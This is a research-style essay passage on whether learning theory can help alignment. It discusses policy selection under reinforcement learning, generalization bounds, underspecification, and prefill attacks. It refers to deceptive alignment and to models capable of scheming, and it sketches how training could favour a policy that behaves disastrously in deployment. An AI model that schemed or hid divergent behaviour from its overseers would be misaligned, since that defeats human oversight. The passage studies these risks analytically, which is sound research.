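*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies that behave differently on different kinds of task. One would expect reinforcement learning to select whichever policy earns the most reward on the training tasks.

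A simplified calculation shows how small a reward advantage a policy needs to dominate a mixture. Suppose each round of training multiplies a policy's share of the mixture by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Policy A earns 0.80 and starts with 99% of the mixture, while policy B earns 0.81 and starts with 1%. Their shares are equal after about 370 rounds, and B has 99% after about 740. The calculation doesn't include B's behaviour on other tasks, so B could be harmless or disastrous in deployment. It shows which policy training would select if both were available, but not how often ordinary pretraining produces a policy like B.

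Experiments also suggest that the stages interact in ways a theory of one stage would miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the last data a model saw in pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the models scored within about one point of one another on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. After identical further training, with either preference data or reinforcement learning, the models ended up far apart. Safety-related text was protective only if it came at the end of pretraining.

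*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints saved after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. After the same later training, the earlier checkpoint reasoned better on unfamiliar tasks and better resisted attacks in which someone else writes the start of the model's answer. It also outperformed the final checkpoint on these tests, even though more pretraining had improved performance on familiar data.

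The two results are consistent with the theorems, but they show that even an exact theoretical prediction of a checkpoint's test error would be a poor guide to how the next stage will change the model.

### A limit on generalization bounds

Some well-known theorems play no part in the arguments about deceptive alignment described earlier. One of them concerns *uniform convergence*, the most common way to prove generalization bounds. This method bounds the gap between training and test error simultaneously for every function the learner might pick, rather than only for the one it does pick. After Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels, many theorists hoped to get useful bounds by considering only the functions that SGD reaches.

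Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that this can fail completely. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label and a huge number that are random noise. Gradient descent builds a linear classifier by adding up the training examples, so its weights contain both the signal and each example's noise. The table uses their settings with 1,000 noise coordinates per training example. A positive total means the classifier is right.

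| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| New example | 4 | Typically within 1 of zero | About 3 to 5 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier gets fewer than one in 20,000 new examples wrong, but it misclassifies every training example when the sign of that example's noise is reversed. Because the noise is symmetric, this reversed dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound must hold for nearly all datasets and all the classifiers they produce, so it must cover at least one classifier together with the reversed dataset it gets wrong. Even the best uniform bound therefore allows an error of nearly 100%, although the true error is close to zero.

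Nagarajan and Kolter also found that published bounds could get worse with more data. When they trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits one example at a time, using ten times as much data cut the test error to about 37% of its previous value but made the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds worsened less with larger batches. Their theorem doesn't cover training with explicit regularization.

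*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why this result is consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. A learning problem can require uniform convergence in general, even if uniform convergence does not explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

### Why researchers pass results over

Irrelevance seems the best explanation for why Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem has not carried over. The theorem matters to someone trying to prove that test error is small, but alignment researchers can usually measure test error, and they worry about behaviour it doesn't capture. The reversed examples show that a model with a tiny test error can fail on a whole dataset, but each one is a mirror image of a training example, and there is no particular reason to expect such examples in deployment. A lack of translators is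 a poor explanation here, since Kolter himself now chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

Another theorem is missing from those arguments even though it makes precise the worry that good test scores don't determine behaviour elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with a random first layer. Two such networks with independently drawn first layers have the same error on ordinary inputs, yet there is a small shift in the inputs that triples the first network's error and barely affects the second's.

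One likely reason the theorem has not carried over to alignment research is that the experiments in the same paper support the same conclusion for networks that people use, so the theorem adds little for a reader who only wants that conclusion as a premise. Difficulty is a less likely reason, because the conclusion is easy to understand even though the derivation is hard.

Research on the edge of stability has not yet established a link between curvature and model behaviour that alignment researchers could use. Simon and colleagues list the relation between curvature, learned features and generalization as an open problem.

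People who translate theory for alignment researchers probably affect which results get attention, as Hubinger's posts on double descent and Murfet and Hoogland's work on singular learning theory suggest. But Hubinger's argument had serious gaps, so a good translator doesn't guarantee that a result is useful.

The preference for experiments has been reasonable so far, because a few training runs can directly measure what a theorem would only bound. But repeated runs are most expensive for the largest models, where the answer matters most. D'Amour's team could pretrain BERT five times, but a developer is unlikely to pretrain its largest model 50 times to see how its behaviour varies. If theorists could predict that variation from small models, as μP lets developers do for learning rates, their predictions would replace experiments that are too expensive to run.

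### Whether theory can arrive in time

Someone who accepts all this may still think theory will come too late. Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. The systems they understand are far simpler than language models, and AI may work out the theory before human researchers do.

Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now quick, and that people from many other fields have joined the search. They add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. This is a fair response to the criticism that theory has failed, but it does little to answer the criticism that theory is slow. They expect theorists to solve their list of open problems within a decade, and say that building up to language models will take considerable time. If developers build models capable of scheming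 in the next few years, a theory on that schedule would come too late for the first of them.

Their better reply is that partial theories can be useful long before anyone has a complete one. They cite scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, new optimizers, and methods that trace a model's outputs to its training data. These are real successes, but the first three mainly help developers train better models, which could leave less time for alignment research. Only the tracing methods bear directly on why a model behaves as it does.

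They doubt that an AI system working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect most breakthroughs to come from scientists using AI. Using AI this way could shorten the decade considerably. It could also help developers build new models faster, so theory would narrow its gap with practice only if AI helped theorists more than developers. Someone would also have to check the results. Software can verify a proof, but finding out whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a particular language model takes experiments.

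AISI's case for theory depends less on a complete account. It wants forecasts that developers could use during training, such as a warning that a certain learning-rate schedule will push a model towards harmful behaviour, early enough to intervene before anyone is harmed or the money is spent. It argues that without such forecasts, developers are proceeding by trial and error. A narrow forecast could be useful even without a general theory. For example, developers could use a reliable estimate of how much a model's refusals vary between training runs to judge how far to trust safety tests on a single run.
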